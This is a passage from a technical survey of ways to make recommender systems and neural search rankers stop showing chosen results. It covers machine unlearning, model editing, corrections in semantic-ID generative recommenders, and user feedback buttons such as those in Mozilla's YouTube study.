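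The size of each batch can matter as much as the algorithm. Lubitzsch and colleagues used SCIF to remove fake users from part of the RSC15 data in batches of different sizes. The model's NDCG ended at 0.016 when they removed one user at a time, 0.010 with batches of two, 0.305 with batches of four, and about 0.335 with batches of 16 or more. With Kookmin, larger batches also raised NDCG, from 0.264 to 0.335. If the same holds for real customers, an operator that uses SCIF to handle each request like Ana's as it arrives could ruin its recommendations. It could instead hide the wine immediately with a filter and unlearn her purchases later, together with those of other customers.

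## Editing a trained model so that chosen results rank lower

In model editing, the operator lists the results to remove and adjusts the model's parameters until those results no longer appear, regardless of which data the model learned them from. Unlearning instead targets the data behind a result, so the result can stay on the page even when the unlearning succeeds.

### From image generators to rankings

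Lai and colleagues trace model editing to work from 2020 on generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator. The idea was to treat one layer of the network as a memory. The layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers k, by a table of weights W, and the product v is what the memory returns for k. The simplest change that makes it return v* instead is

new W = W + (v* − v)kᵀ / |k|²

where kᵀ is k written as a row and |k| is its length. The new table returns exactly v* for k. For an input at right angles to k it returns the same product as before, and for anything in between the product changes partly.

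Researchers then applied the idea to language models to correct single facts without retraining. *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to locate the neurons that hold a piece of knowledge and modify only those. The edited model should give the new answer to the chosen question and related ones, and keep its old answers to all other questions. *GenRecEdit* (2026) uses this procedure on recommenders that generate item identifiers.

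Model editing is harder to apply to a ranking. A language model's answer to one question can change while its other answers stay the same, but an item can't drop in a ranking unless something else rises. *WeightRec* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about edits that promote items: all items compete for the same few places, so lifting some pushes others off users' lists. Customers also share the model's parameters. Those with similar tastes have embeddings that point in similar directions, so an edit for one can also affect the others, which it wouldn't do if their embeddings were at right angles.

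### Pushing one item below the others

Lai and colleagues edit a recommender by training it briefly on the complaints. For each listed pair of a user u and an unwanted item i, they take the other items j in the user's top results and minimize

loss = −Σ log σ(score(u, j) − score(u, i))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is close to zero when all the other items score well above the unwanted one. It depends only on the differences between scores.

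Suppose Eva, whose embedding is (1, 0), complains about gin, which has the embedding (1.0, 0.2). The other item in her results is a kettle, (0.8, 0.6). Gin scores 1.0 for her and the kettle 0.8. The size of the correction depends on how wrong the order is: σ(1.0 − 0.8) is 0.55, and a step size of 0.5 makes that 0.275. One step then changes three embeddings:

new gin = gin − 0.275 × Eva = (0.725, 0.2)

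new kettle = kettle + 0.275 × Eva = (1.075, 0.6)

new Eva = Eva + 0.275 × (kettle − gin) = (0.945, 0.110)

Finn, a customer with the embedding (0.9, 0.3), has asked for nothing.

| Item | Eva before | Eva after | Finn before | Finn after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gin | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kettle | 0.80 | 1.08 | 0.90 | 1.15 |

The step puts the kettle first for Eva, as she wanted, and also for Finn. The same arithmetic corrects an error nobody had reported if Finn also dislikes gin, and causes spillover if he likes it.

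A smaller step would also have reversed Finn's order. The smallest change to the two items that makes Eva's scores equal moves gin to (0.9, 0.2) and the kettle to (0.9, 0.6), which gives Finn scores of 0.87 for gin and 0.99 for the kettle. His order reverses before hers because his preference for gin was weaker. In document search, *Embedding Surgery* (2026) similarly looks for the smallest changes to the document embeddings that put a relevant document above an irrelevant one by a set margin. By default it moves both documents, and variants restrict which may change. In the example, moving only the gin or only the kettle also reverses Finn's order.

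The shop could instead change only Eva's embedding. The order of her results would then flip after four steps and Finn's would not change, but the edit could not correct anyone else's results.

### Why the choice of loss matters

Binary cross-entropy, a common alternative, treats each pair separately and trains the model to predict "no" for Eva and gin. Lai and colleagues found that with matrix factorisation, the simple inner-product model, this barely changed other results but corrected almost none of the similar unlisted errors. Zhao and colleagues saw a comparable effect when they replaced the ranking loss in their unlearning method with binary cross-entropy. On the film ratings, deleted items fell by the equivalent of a drop from 10th place to about 48th, instead of 265th.

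The result with matrix factorisation is near zero because cross-entropy changes only Eva's embedding and the gin's. For every other customer, gin falls and the items below it move up or stay where they were, so an unlisted error can hardly fall unless it also involves gin. The ranking loss also raises the other items on Eva's list, which pushes down the items they overtake on other customers' lists.

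This is another way the collaboration score, which counts corrections of unlisted errors, can rise by chance. With lists of 50, ten complaints can raise up to 490 items, and some of the errors those items overtake will have nothing in common with the complaints.

### What ten edits did to everyone's lists

Lai and colleagues tested twelve methods on product ratings from Epinions and video logs from KuaiRand and QB-video. Each dataset has between 16,000 and 28,000 users. On each, they trained a matrix factorisation model and two graph networks, LightGCN and XSimGCL. In each of ten runs, they picked ten user-item pairs where the model recommended an item despite the user's negative feedback on it. They then edited the model and measured the results, which they averaged across runs.

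All the methods except one, which did badly on nearly everything, removed at least 91% of the listed pairs in every setting, and most removed all of them. This is partly by design, since the paper's own method, EFT (editing fine-tuning), trains for up to 20 rounds and stops early only once the listed pairs no longer appear in the users' lists.

The table shows the method with the best combined score in each setting. Prudence measures the overlap between old and new results. If an edit replaces c of the k items in each list, prudence is (k − c)/(k + c), so c = k × (1 − prudence)/(1 + prudence). The last column uses k = 50, the length of the lists from which the researchers drew the edits.

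| Data and model | Best method | Collaboration | Prudence | Items replaced per list of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epinions, matrix factorisation | SPMF | 80% | 89% | 2.9 |
| Epinions, LightGCN | EFT | 69% | 83% | 4.7 |
| Epinions, XSimGCL | EFT | 58% | 89% | 2.9 |
| KuaiRand, matrix factorisation | SPMF | 68% | 88% | 3.1 |
| KuaiRand, LightGCN | EFT | 59% | 83% | 4.7 |
| KuaiRand, XSimGCL | EFT | 52% | 85% | 4.2 |
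| QB-video, matrix factorisation | SPMF | 81% | 81% | 5.3 |
| QB-video, LightGCN | EFT | 69% | 89% | 2.9 |
| QB-video, XSimGCL | EFT | 57% | 92% | 2.0 |

On Epinions, a prudence of 83% meant that the average user lost almost five of 50 recommendations, or about 83,000 replacements across 17,871 users. A filter would have needed only ten replacements to handle the same ten complaints.

Average ranking quality does not show this. NDCG for LightGCN on Epinions fell from 0.0747 to 0.0741, less than 1%. The edit would easily pass a test requiring 95% of the original quality, because the test data contained no information about most of the items that entered or left the recommendation lists.

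The best method depends on the model. EFT did best with both graph networks. It adjusts the finished embeddings of users and items directly, without passing the correction through the graph. Sending the same correction back through LightGCN's graph on Epinions reduced collaboration from 69% to 46%. With matrix factorisation, SPMF was clearly better. It mixes the complaints with a sample of the original training data, which reintroduces information about what customers have in common. With LightGCN, which already has that information, SPMF replaced about 15 of every 50 items on Epinions.

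KuaiRand is the most relevant dataset for real complaints because its negative feedback comes from people pressing a dislike button, rather than from low ratings or unopened videos. For each of the three models, the best method corrected a smaller share of unlisted errors on KuaiRand than on any other dataset. Lai and colleagues suggest that this is because dislikes are stronger and more targeted. If so, editing generalises least well from the kind of feedback that is most like a request.

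In a test with XSimGCL on QB-video, most methods corrected more unlisted errors as the list of complaints grew, but they also disturbed more of the other results. EFT still removed every listed pair, while the other methods began to miss some.

### Using an edit in a live system

Lai and colleagues suggest that an operator could run the edited model beside the original and use its ranking to adjust the final scores. In their simplest version, each item's score is multiplied by

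candidates / (candidates + rank after the edit)

This is much weaker than the edit itself. Suppose there are 500 candidates and the edit has moved gin from first place to 51st. Gin keeps 500/551, or 91%, of its original score, while the item now in first place keeps 99.8%. If gin originally led by more than about 10%, it still ranks first. Even an item in last place keeps half its score. An operator can strengthen the effect by raising the factor to a higher power, but like any penalty, it can't guarantee that Eva never sees gin.

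Deploying the edited model itself avoids that problem until the next training run. Huang and colleagues tested two ways of combining edits with regular training on new data, in a system where a language model inspects a recommender and writes edits to its parameters as short programs. Their edits were meant to improve recommendations, not suppress results. One method wrote each edit into the parameters and continued training from there, while the other kept the edits separate and reapplied them after every round of training. Keeping them separate was significantly better in two of nine settings and never significantly worse. For one model on Amazon beauty products, NDCG was 2.85% with separate edits and 2.12% with edits written in. Huang and colleagues attributed the difference to later training overwriting the edits.

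The shop should store the instruction as well as the edited numbers, because the old purchases are still in the log.

In the same study, when the language model judged its edits on the data it had used to write them, the edited recommender did worse on film ratings than the unedited one, with an NDCG of 5.31% against 6.16%. When later data was held back for the test, the edited recommender reached 6.72%. A shop that checks only the complaints on its list would be making a similar mistake.

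Editing also gives dishonest users more power than filtering does. Lai and colleagues warn that someone could report good items as unwanted to get them removed. If a seller uses ten fake accounts to complain about a rival's blender, a filter hides the blender only from those accounts, but an edit can lower its rank for real customers.

### Making a search engine forget

In web search, the unwanted result is a document that appears for a query. Many search engines now use neural rankers, networks that score how relevant a document's text is to a query. *Neural Machine Unranking* (Hou, Finke and Cosma, 2024) proposes a method for making such rankers forget chosen queries or documents, either to protect privacy or to remove outdated information. For example, a search for EU member states should no longer return the United Kingdom. Retraining may not remove outdated information, so the method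 lets the operator choose how far the forgotten results should fall.

Existing unlearning methods did badly at this, mainly because researchers had designed them for classifiers. A classifier divides a total probability of 100% among a fixed set of labels, so it has forgotten a label once that label's probability is no higher than chance. A ranker's scores have no fixed scale, so a score of 30 may put a document first under one model and near the bottom under another. One popular method trains the model to imitate a randomly initialised network on the data to be forgotten, but with a ranker this can raise the scores it was supposed to lower.

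The queries and documents also overlap. If a search for a week's itinerary in London has two good answers and the author of one withdraws it, the ranker has to forget one pair and keep another with the same query. Hou and colleagues call the retained pairs that share a query or document with the forget set entangled. Their method, CoCoL (contrastive and consistent loss), treats these separately. Each step combines a forgotten pair with a randomly chosen entangled one and reduces

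max(0, (s − m)/(s + m)) + |(o′ − s′)/(o′ + s′)|

In the first term, s is the forgotten pair's current score and m is the lowest score the original model gives any document for that query. In the second, o′ and s′ are the entangled pair's original and current scores. If the withdrawn itinerary scores 30 and the worst document 10, the first term is 20/40, or 0.5, and it reaches zero when the itinerary's score drops to 10. If the other itinerary has slipped from 28 to 24, the second term adds 4/52, or 0.08. A separate phase applies the second kind of penalty to relevant and irrelevant pairs unconnected to the forget set. The ratios make sense only while scores stay positive. For example, the penalty for a score that went from 2 to −1.9 would be 39.

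Training stops when the forget set reaches a chosen mean reciprocal rank (MRR). MRR is the average, across queries, of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document, so it is 0.5 if that document always comes second.

Hou and colleagues tested four rankers built on BERT, an older language model, on two standard search collections, MS MARCO and TREC CAR. They removed 5%, 15% or 25% of the relevant pairs. The table gives the MRR for one MS MARCO test, in which a ranker that reads the query and document together had to forget queries that made up 25% of the relevant pairs.

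| Method | Forgotten queries | Entangled pairs | Other retained pairs | New queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| More training on retained data only | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Reversed gradient | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Imitating a random network | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Weakening selected parameters | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Training on wrong labels | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
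| CoCoL | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

The target for the forgotten queries was 0.44, the retrained model's score on queries it had never seen. CoCoL came close to this score and lost little performance elsewhere. The older methods either forgot too little or damaged the retained results along with the forgotten ones, and a model trained on wrong labels could no longer rank. In a separate test, leaving the entangled pairs out of CoCoL's loss made results on the retained and new queries much worse.

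CoCoL was faster than retraining when the target was moderate. When Hou and colleagues set the target at half the retrained model's score on new queries, CoCoL took longer than retraining on most tasks. CoCoL also needed hundreds of passes through the data with Duet, a ranker that predates BERT.

### Putting a substitute in the gap

When a document drops out of the results, something else has to take its place. In Hou, Finke and Cosma (2024), in *Neural Corrective Machine Unranking*, the same team argues that an obvious gap may draw attention to the removal, and that the next document in line may be a poor or misleading answer. Their second method, CuRD (corrective unranking distillation), gives the forgotten document's score to a chosen substitute. For each forgotten pair, the loss is

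max(0, s − m) + max(0, o − t)

Here s is the forgotten document's current score, o is its original score, m is now the lowest score among a small sample of irrelevant documents, and t is the substitute's score. If the forgotten document starts at 30, the lowest irrelevant one scores 10 and the substitute scores 12, the loss is 20 + 18 = 38. It reaches zero once the forgotten document falls to 10 and the substitute rises to 30. The loss uses differences instead of CoCoL's ratios, so negative scores cause no problems. Another term penalises the model if other relevant documents lose points or irrelevant ones gain them.

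In the main test, the same four rankers had to forget 10% of the relevant pairs from the same two collections, split about evenly between removed queries and removed documents. The table shows averages over all eight combinations of ranker and collection. The first two columns cover removed documents. The first is the average of 1 divided by the position of the highest-ranked forgotten document, so lower is better. The second measures how closely the substitutes took over the old positions, with 1 as a perfect score.

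| Method | Forgotten documents | Substitutes | Retained queries | New queries | Time, as a share of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining with substitutes | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 100% |
| Training on wrong labels | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 6% |
| CoCoL with training on substitutes | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 745% |
| CuRD | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 46% |

CuRD moved the forgotten documents far down the ranking in about half the time retraining takes, and hardly affected the other results. CoCoL did much worse here than in its own study. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CoCoL because it had to alternate with training on substitute documents, which it was not designed to do, but Hou and colleagues also concede that CoCoL is sensitive to its settings.

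When one ranker was retrained from scratch on TREC CAR without the forgotten pairs, it scored 0.905 on the removed queries. A score that high is possible only if a forgotten document still ranked first for at least 81% of those queries. These rankers take the text as input, so they can probably give a high rank to a document that answers a question without having been trained on the two together. Deleting the training pairs from a neural search engine can therefore leave the result in the same position.

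The experiment's weak point is its substitutes, which Hou and colleagues assigned at random from documents that weren't relevant to the query. The high scores therefore show that CuRD can put almost any document in a chosen position, but they don't measure whether searchers got a better answer. An operator would have to do the editorial work of finding a suitable replacement for every removed result. The measure also gives substantial credit for near misses. If the substitute for a first-placed document comes second, the pair still scores 0.75, while a pair whose substitute is nowhere near the top scores about 0.

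CuRD has to forget and correct at the same time, and it needs both the forgotten and the retained data. Hou and colleagues see this as a problem when a removal can't wait but the correction can. As with urgent deletions, a filter could hide the document in the meantime.

It is less clear when the operator should go on to edit the ranker. Both studies measured forgetting only on the listed pairs, which a rule can block completely. An edit would be worthwhile if it also worked for a reworded query, such as "which countries belong to the EU" instead of "EU member states", but neither study's measure of forgetting covers that case.

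## Correcting recommenders that generate item identifiers

Some newer recommenders generate the next item's semantic identifier, a short sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text, instead of storing an embedding for each item. Similar items share some of these tokens. Items that share a token also depend on the same parameters, so a correction aimed at one item can affect how the model recommends the others.

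### From an item to a sequence of tokens

Spotify uses a recommender of this kind for podcasts. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (D'Amico, De Nadai and colleagues, 2026) describes how it builds the identifiers. A text encoder turns an episode's title and description into an embedding. The program compares the embedding with 256 reference points, and the number of the nearest one becomes the first token. It then subtracts that reference point, compares the remainder with a second set of 256, and continues until the episode has four tokens, such as 13, 65, 188 and 7. Early tokens tend to stand for broad subjects such as news, and later ones for narrower subjects such as sports news. Four tokens with 256 possible values each allow about 4.3 billion identifiers, but the model has to learn only 1,024 new tokens.

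The model takes a listener's recent episodes as a list of identifiers and generates identifiers for what the listener may play next. A lookup table maps these to episodes, which a later stage ranks. In a live test, the system increased listening to shows outside people's habits by up to 5.4% and the discovery of new shows by up to 14.3%.

Snapchat uses the same approach for short videos. In *LLM-Based Generative Retrieval for Snapchat Content Recommendation* (2026), Collins, Ren and colleagues report that viewing time rose by 0.37% when a model built on a pretrained language model replaced an older generative one. Snapchat's identifiers have three tokens, and only 32.1% of the videos have an identifier of their own. A separate table lists the videos for each identifier. The model gives videos with the same identifier a single probability, so changing the model cannot lower one without lowering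 the others. To lower only one, Snapchat would have to remove it from the table or filter it later. Snapchat also generates the recommendations once a day and stores them, so a change to the table alone would not reach users until the next run.

### Two blenders with the same first token

An item's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the customer's history and the tokens before it:

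P(item) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × …

Suppose the shop from the earlier sections sells four products and identifies each with two tokens. The blender that fake accounts promoted is (7, 3), and an honest rival is (7, 5). For one customer, the model gives token 7 a probability of 0.5 and, after token 7, gives token 3 a probability of 0.6 and token 5 a probability of 0.4. The promoted blender's probability is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, which the shop wants to lower to 0.06.

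| Product | Identifier | Before | First token lowered | Second token lowered | Both adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 2, 1 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Promoted blender | 7, 3 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Rival blender | 7, 5 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Toaster | 2, 4 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

If the shop lowers the probability of token 7 from 0.5 to 0.1, both blenders lose four fifths of their probability, and the rival blender drops to last place. If the shop instead lowers only the promoted blender's second token, from 0.6 to 0.12, the rival gains all the probability the promoted blender loses and rises to first place. To share that probability among the other three products in proportion to their original probabilities, the shop has to lower token 7 to 0.33 and the second token to 0.18.

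The program's search method can make the first kind of error worse. Calculating the probability of every item would take too long, so the program uses beam search: after each token, it keeps a fixed number of the most likely partial sequences and drops the rest. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Semantic IDs* that dropping a partial sequence removes every item whose identifier begins with it. If the probability of a first token falls too far, all the blenders can disappear from the page, even one that fits the customer's history well.

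In Amazon's beauty data, Lubitzsch and colleagues found that a product shared the first token of its identifier with an average of 83 other products, and the first two tokens with about three. In a catalogue of 167,428 food products, the average for the first token was 1,034. Converting items to identifiers also changes which items are closest to each other. Wang and colleagues tested eight ways of building identifiers and found that, on average, only 32.2% of an item's ten nearest neighbours were still among its ten nearest after the conversion, though other fairly similar items usually replaced the missing ones.

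The shop can still use an override without causing this spillover. The program normally searches only identifiers that exist in the catalogue, so the shop can remove (7, 3) from the permitted list for one customer or for everyone. But banning the item is too strong a correction for the spam campaign.

### A penalty for disturbing the neighbours

Lubitzsch and colleagues designed neighbourhood-aware unlearning (NAU) to control where the lost probability goes. It trains the finished model briefly on

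loss = retain + 0.1 × forget + 0.01 × separate + 0.01 × neighbours

For a single promoted item, the four terms are averages of the following quantities:

| Term | Quantity | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|
| Retain | −log P(next item) | Genuine interactions |
| Forget | log P(promoted item) | Fake interactions |
| Separate | −log [P(next item) / (P(next item) + P(promoted item))] | Genuine interactions |
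| Neighbours | −log (total probability of the neighbours) | Fake interactions |

The retain term repairs the recommendations in general. The forget term uses gradient ascent to lower the promoted item's probability when the model is given the fake users' histories. Real customers have other histories, so the separation term also pushes the item below whatever those customers chose next. The full formula includes a setting for how sharply it does this. The last term raises the total probability of the eight products whose original embeddings were most similar to the promoted item's.

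If the rival blender is the only neighbour in the example, the last term starts at −log 0.20, or 1.61. It rises to 3.22 if the shop lowers the first token's probability and falls to 0.82 if the shop lowers the second's, so it steers training away from the first error. However, 0.82 is also below 1.31, the term's value when both tokens are right. The term always falls as the neighbours gain probability, so its weight has to be small.

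### Good on average, worse nearby

Lubitzsch and colleagues tested NAU on TIGER, a standard research model of this kind, using the simulated spam campaigns described earlier. The table shows the effect of each term for promoted products of medium popularity in the beauty data. The retrained model never ranked these products in its top ten. The last two columns give NDCG as a share of the retrained model's, first for all test cases and then for those in which the customer's next item had the same first token as the promoted product.

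| Correction | Lists showing the promoted product | Quality overall | Quality among items sharing the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.753% | 94.8% | 87.1% |
| Retain | 0.692% | 97.2% | 106.3% |
| Retain and forget | 0.021% | 97.0% | 87.0% |
| Retain, forget and strong separation (0.1) | 0.000% | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| All four terms | 0.000% | 97.0% | 108.1% |
| Retain, forget and strong neighbours (0.1) | 0.000% | 94.2% | 167.0% |

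With the retain and forget terms, the promoted product almost disappeared, and overall quality stayed at 97.0% of the retrained model's, which would satisfy the 95% requirement. Quality was only 87.0% among products with the same first token as the promoted product, which an operator that checked only the overall figure would have missed.

Forgetting cancelled the improvement that further training on genuine data had brought, but it didn't leave the neighbours worse off than before the correction, because the spam had already lowered their quality to 87.1%. Strong separation, however, did new damage that wasn't visible in the overall figure.

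Adding the neighbourhood term raised quality among these products to 108.1% of the retrained model's. Exceeding that standard is not clearly a success, since it may mean that the neighbours now rank higher than genuine data would put them. At ten times the weight, the figure reached 167.0%, while overall quality fell below 95%.

These local figures are based on few customers. There were 523 test cases, and the retrained model ranked the right item in its top ten in only about 30. NAU's advantage over the version with only the retain and forget terms was 21 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 36. Across three popularity levels in three datasets, the advantage was positive in eight of nine comparisons, but the interval excluded zero in only two, both in the beauty data.

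Changing only the tokens' embeddings was not enough. When Lubitzsch and colleagues froze the rest of the network, the promoted products of medium popularity still appeared in 0.5% to 1.3% of lists, depending on which tokens could change. Most of what the model had learned from the spam was evidently in parameters used for the whole catalogue.

### How the other methods failed

The next table compares NAU with other methods on all three datasets. As before, distance is the gap between the promoted product's exposure under each method and its exposure under the retrained model. Here it is given in percentage points and averaged over unpopular, moderately popular and popular products.

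| Method | Distance, beauty | Distance, sports | Distance, toys | Quality overall, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.902 | 0.168 | 0.221 | 95.4–100.0% |
| More training on genuine data | 0.767 | 0.281 | 0.823 | 96.4–102.5% |
| SCIF | 1.309 | 0.467 | 1.232 | 94.7–99.8% |
| TRACER | 1.063 | 0.410 | 1.079 | 95.7–99.8% |
| Kookmin | 0.476 | 0.148 | 0.558 | 77.0–81.0% |
| Seif | 0.243 | 0.139 | 0.206 | 59.9–66.6% |
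| Fanchuan | 0.072 | 0.139 | 0.073 | 23.3–32.6% |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.072 | 0.139 | 0.073 | 0.3–2.2% |
| Gradient ascent with repair | 0.106 | 0.137 | 0.195 | 95.9–101.8% |
| NAU | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.074 | 96.2–101.8% |

SCIF, TRACER and further training on genuine data kept the recommendations good, but in eight of nine cases they left the promoted product further from its proper exposure than with no correction. Kookmin, Seif, Fanchuan and gradient ascent without repair mostly brought it closer but badly damaged the recommendations. Only gradient ascent with repair came near NAU on both exposure and recommendation quality.

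NAU came no closer to the retrained model than a filter that hid the promoted products from everyone would have, apart from 0.001 points in the sports data. The retrained model showed those products in 0.072%, 0.139% and 0.073% of lists, so the filter's distances would have been exactly 0.072, 0.139 and 0.073. In a further beauty test with a different way of building identifiers, NAU never showed the popular products, although the retrained model sometimes did. SCIF and more training on genuine data came about twice as close. Lubitzsch and colleagues blame the separation term and suggest adapting its weight to each item. Until someone does this, an honest seller of a popular blender would lose about as much from NAU as from a ban.

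NAU took 3.9 seconds to remove a spam campaign from the beauty model, while retraining took 15,586 seconds (more than four hours). That makes NAU about 4,000 times as fast, well above the factor of 1,000 that companies asked for in the *ERASE* interviews. But NAU has been tested only on single batches of deletions, and several methods in *ERASE* broke down only after a series of requests.

### When the neighbours are unwanted too

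Someone who asks for no more wine may not want liqueur either. For such requests, Lubitzsch and colleagues reverse the sign of the neighbourhood term, giving it a weight of −1, so that training also makes similar items less likely to be recommended. They also omit the separation term.

The clearest benefit was for guns and rifles. Forgetting without the neighbourhood term lowered the share of requesting users with a gun or rifle in their top ten from 49.8% to 27.6%. Adding the term lowered it further to 11.1%, with a decrease in each of five runs. However, overall quality was 92.4% of the retrained model's, and users who had made no request also saw guns less often, in 0.5% of cases compared with 1.4% without the term. Because the term acts on a kind of product rather than on particular users, some customers who wanted hunting equipment would have stopped seeing it in their recommendations.

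The neighbourhood term helped less elsewhere. For hair-loss products, NAU lowered the rate from 14.9% to 9.4%, but gradient ascent alone reached the same rate in less than a tenth of the time. For toy weapons, the rate was 5.0% without the term and 9.7% with it, though the term gave better overall quality. With so few requesting users, either difference could be due to chance. The hair-loss correction took 3.7 seconds, while retraining took 17,399 seconds and did not lower the rate.

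### Giving items new identifiers

In *TRACER*, one of the methods in the comparison, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the conflict over shared tokens by assigning different tokens to the items that belong to an unwanted concept. They choose tokens that make the concept easier to forget with little effect on other items, and add a training term that keeps the remaining items consistent in meaning. In the blender example, the shop might change the promoted product's identifier from (7, 3) to (9, 1). It could then lower token 9 without affecting the rival.

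Identifiers leave some room for such changes, because a product's meaning doesn't fix its exact tokens. Wang and colleagues reordered the fields of product descriptions without changing any words, for example by putting the title before the description instead of after it. On average, 38.4% of the products received a different identifier. This flexibility is a drawback for corrections aimed at particular tokens, because if a seller relists the same blender with its text in another order, the new listing may have tokens that the correction doesn't affect.

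Chen, Cheng and colleagues report that TRACER removes the chosen concepts and preserves recommendation quality much better than earlier methods. In tests by Lubitzsch and colleagues, it preserved quality but removed less. After TRACER's correction, 32.9% of the requesting users still had a gun or rifle in their top ten recommendations, compared with 29.3% after full retraining. For toy weapons, the figure was 11.2%, down from 16.2%.

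TRACER was designed to erase a concept from the model, which is a different task from handling those requests or the spam campaigns. All customers share one set of identifiers, so new tokens for wine would affect Ben's recommendations as well as Ana's. The method would suit a shop that wants to stop recommending alcohol to anyone. The shop would also have to update the lookup table and the customers' histories, since the model reads past purchases as identifiers.

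### Edits that add items

*GenRecEdit* also changes the weights of such a model directly, but for the opposite purpose, which is to get new products recommended. A product launched after training can have an identifier immediately, because the identifier depends only on the product's description, but the model hardly ever generates it. The model often gets the first token right and then continues with a sequence from its training data.

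To correct this, the method finds existing products similar to the new one and borrows the histories of customers who chose them. It turns each token into a separate edit, which should make the model generate that token after a given history and the tokens before it. For each position in the identifier, a simple classifier finds the layer where the inputs for new products are easiest to distinguish from those for old ones. The method then changes that layer's weights by

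ΔW = R Kᵀ (λC + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

K contains the layer's inputs for the requested edits, R contains the changes wanted in its outputs, and C summarises the inputs from the original training data. This extends the memory update from the previous section to many requests at once. The term λC limits the change in directions common in the original inputs, so a larger λ protects existing products better but weakens the edits for new ones.

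On Amazon's phone data, the edit raised NDCG for new products from 0.0014 to 0.0052 and lowered it for existing products by 6.5%. Retraining with the borrowed histories lowered NDCG for existing products by 25.9%, and training the finished model further on those histories alone lowered it by 87.0%. The edit took 9.5% as long as retraining.

These results depended on activating each edit only while the model generates the token at that edit's position. When the researchers left all the edits on, NDCG across all products fell from 0.0064 to practically zero. A single edit for the whole identifier also failed, with an NDCG of 0.0002.

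An edit can thus act on one position in the identifier, which the shop needs in order to lower the promoted blender's second token more than its first. *GenRecEdit* does not test removing or demoting an item, however, and removal could well be harder. An edit that adds a product has a definite token to raise at each position. To remove one, the operator must also decide which tokens should gain, and the blender example shows how much the result depends on that choice. Removal also has to weaken tokens that other products rely on, whereas the sequences for new products were ones the model had rarely generated. The 6.5% loss is an average over all existing products, so the loss could be larger among those that share a first token with the edited ones.

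## Corrections that users make through feedback controls

The operator's staff must carry out all the corrections described so far. Users can also try to correct their own results with buttons such as "not interested", "don't recommend this channel" and "dislike". They can rarely tell from a button's label what the system will do with a click.

### What a click can change

A click can add a filter that applies only to the user who clicked. If Ana blocks a wine merchant, that merchant won't appear on the next page she loads. Other data can't override the filter, but it covers only the merchant she blocked.

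A click can also become a training example. The model then has to fit Ana's click along with everything else in the log. Suppose the log holds her 12 wine purchases, each with a target score of 10, and her click on "not interested" adds one record with a target of 0. Leaving all other data aside, the score with the smallest squared error is the average target, 120/13, or about 9.2. She would have to click 12 times in total to bring it down to 5. The operator could give each click more weight, but the click would still have no effect until the next training run.

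A click can also alter the stored history that some models read whenever they make a recommendation. The change can take effect on the next page, without any training. But if Ana removes one of her 12 purchases from the history, the model still reads the other 11.

According to *What changed*, a guide for marketers to X's code, muting or blocking an account affects both the filters and the scoring, while "not interested" affects only the scoring. In Twitter's older code, according to one programmer's reading in *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, clicking "not interested" multiplied the scores of all posts by the post's author by 0.2, for that user only. The multiplier then rose linearly to 0.6 after 70 days and 1 after 140, which ended the penalty.

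Users' viewing behaviour can also contradict the feedback they give. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that people in the KuaiRand video data sometimes flagged a video as unwanted after watching it for a long time. A system that treats watching as approval then has conflicting signals about the video.

### Mozilla's volunteers

In 2022 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published a test of four YouTube controls. The test drew on 22,722 volunteers and about 568 million videos, according to Mozilla's *Does this button work?* The volunteers installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on every video. The extension randomly assigned them to five groups, according to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*. For four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube a "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or "remove from watch history" signal. For the fifth,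 it sent nothing, as a baseline.

They then paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube recommended to the same person afterwards. If the two videos were too similar, the pair counted as a bad recommendation. Research assistants judged about 40,000 pairs, and a model trained on their judgments estimated the rest. In the baseline group, about 2.3% of pairs were bad.

Compared with that group, "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removal from the watch history 29%, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%. These percentages come from pairs that the assistants judged. An early version of the model had selected those pairs as likely matches, so they are not a random sample of YouTube's recommendations, but the comparison between groups still holds.

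Even the channel button did not filter out every video from a rejected channel. Such videos made up about 0.4% of later recommendations in the baseline group and 0.1% in the group that had asked YouTube to stop recommending the channel. Some volunteers may have found the channel again through search and watched it, but Mozilla thought this was unlikely to explain every case.

According to *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*, YouTube replied that the method didn't account for how its controls work. This objection has some merit, since a button that blocks one channel doesn't necessarily block similar videos from others. Mozilla answered that users can't know that. It recommended labels that state the effect, such as "Block future recommendations on this topic". It also wanted YouTube to give feedback more weight than watch time, because volunteers had described watching "guilty pleasures"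 and clickbait that they didn't want more of.

### Accounts that watched a topic and tried to remove it

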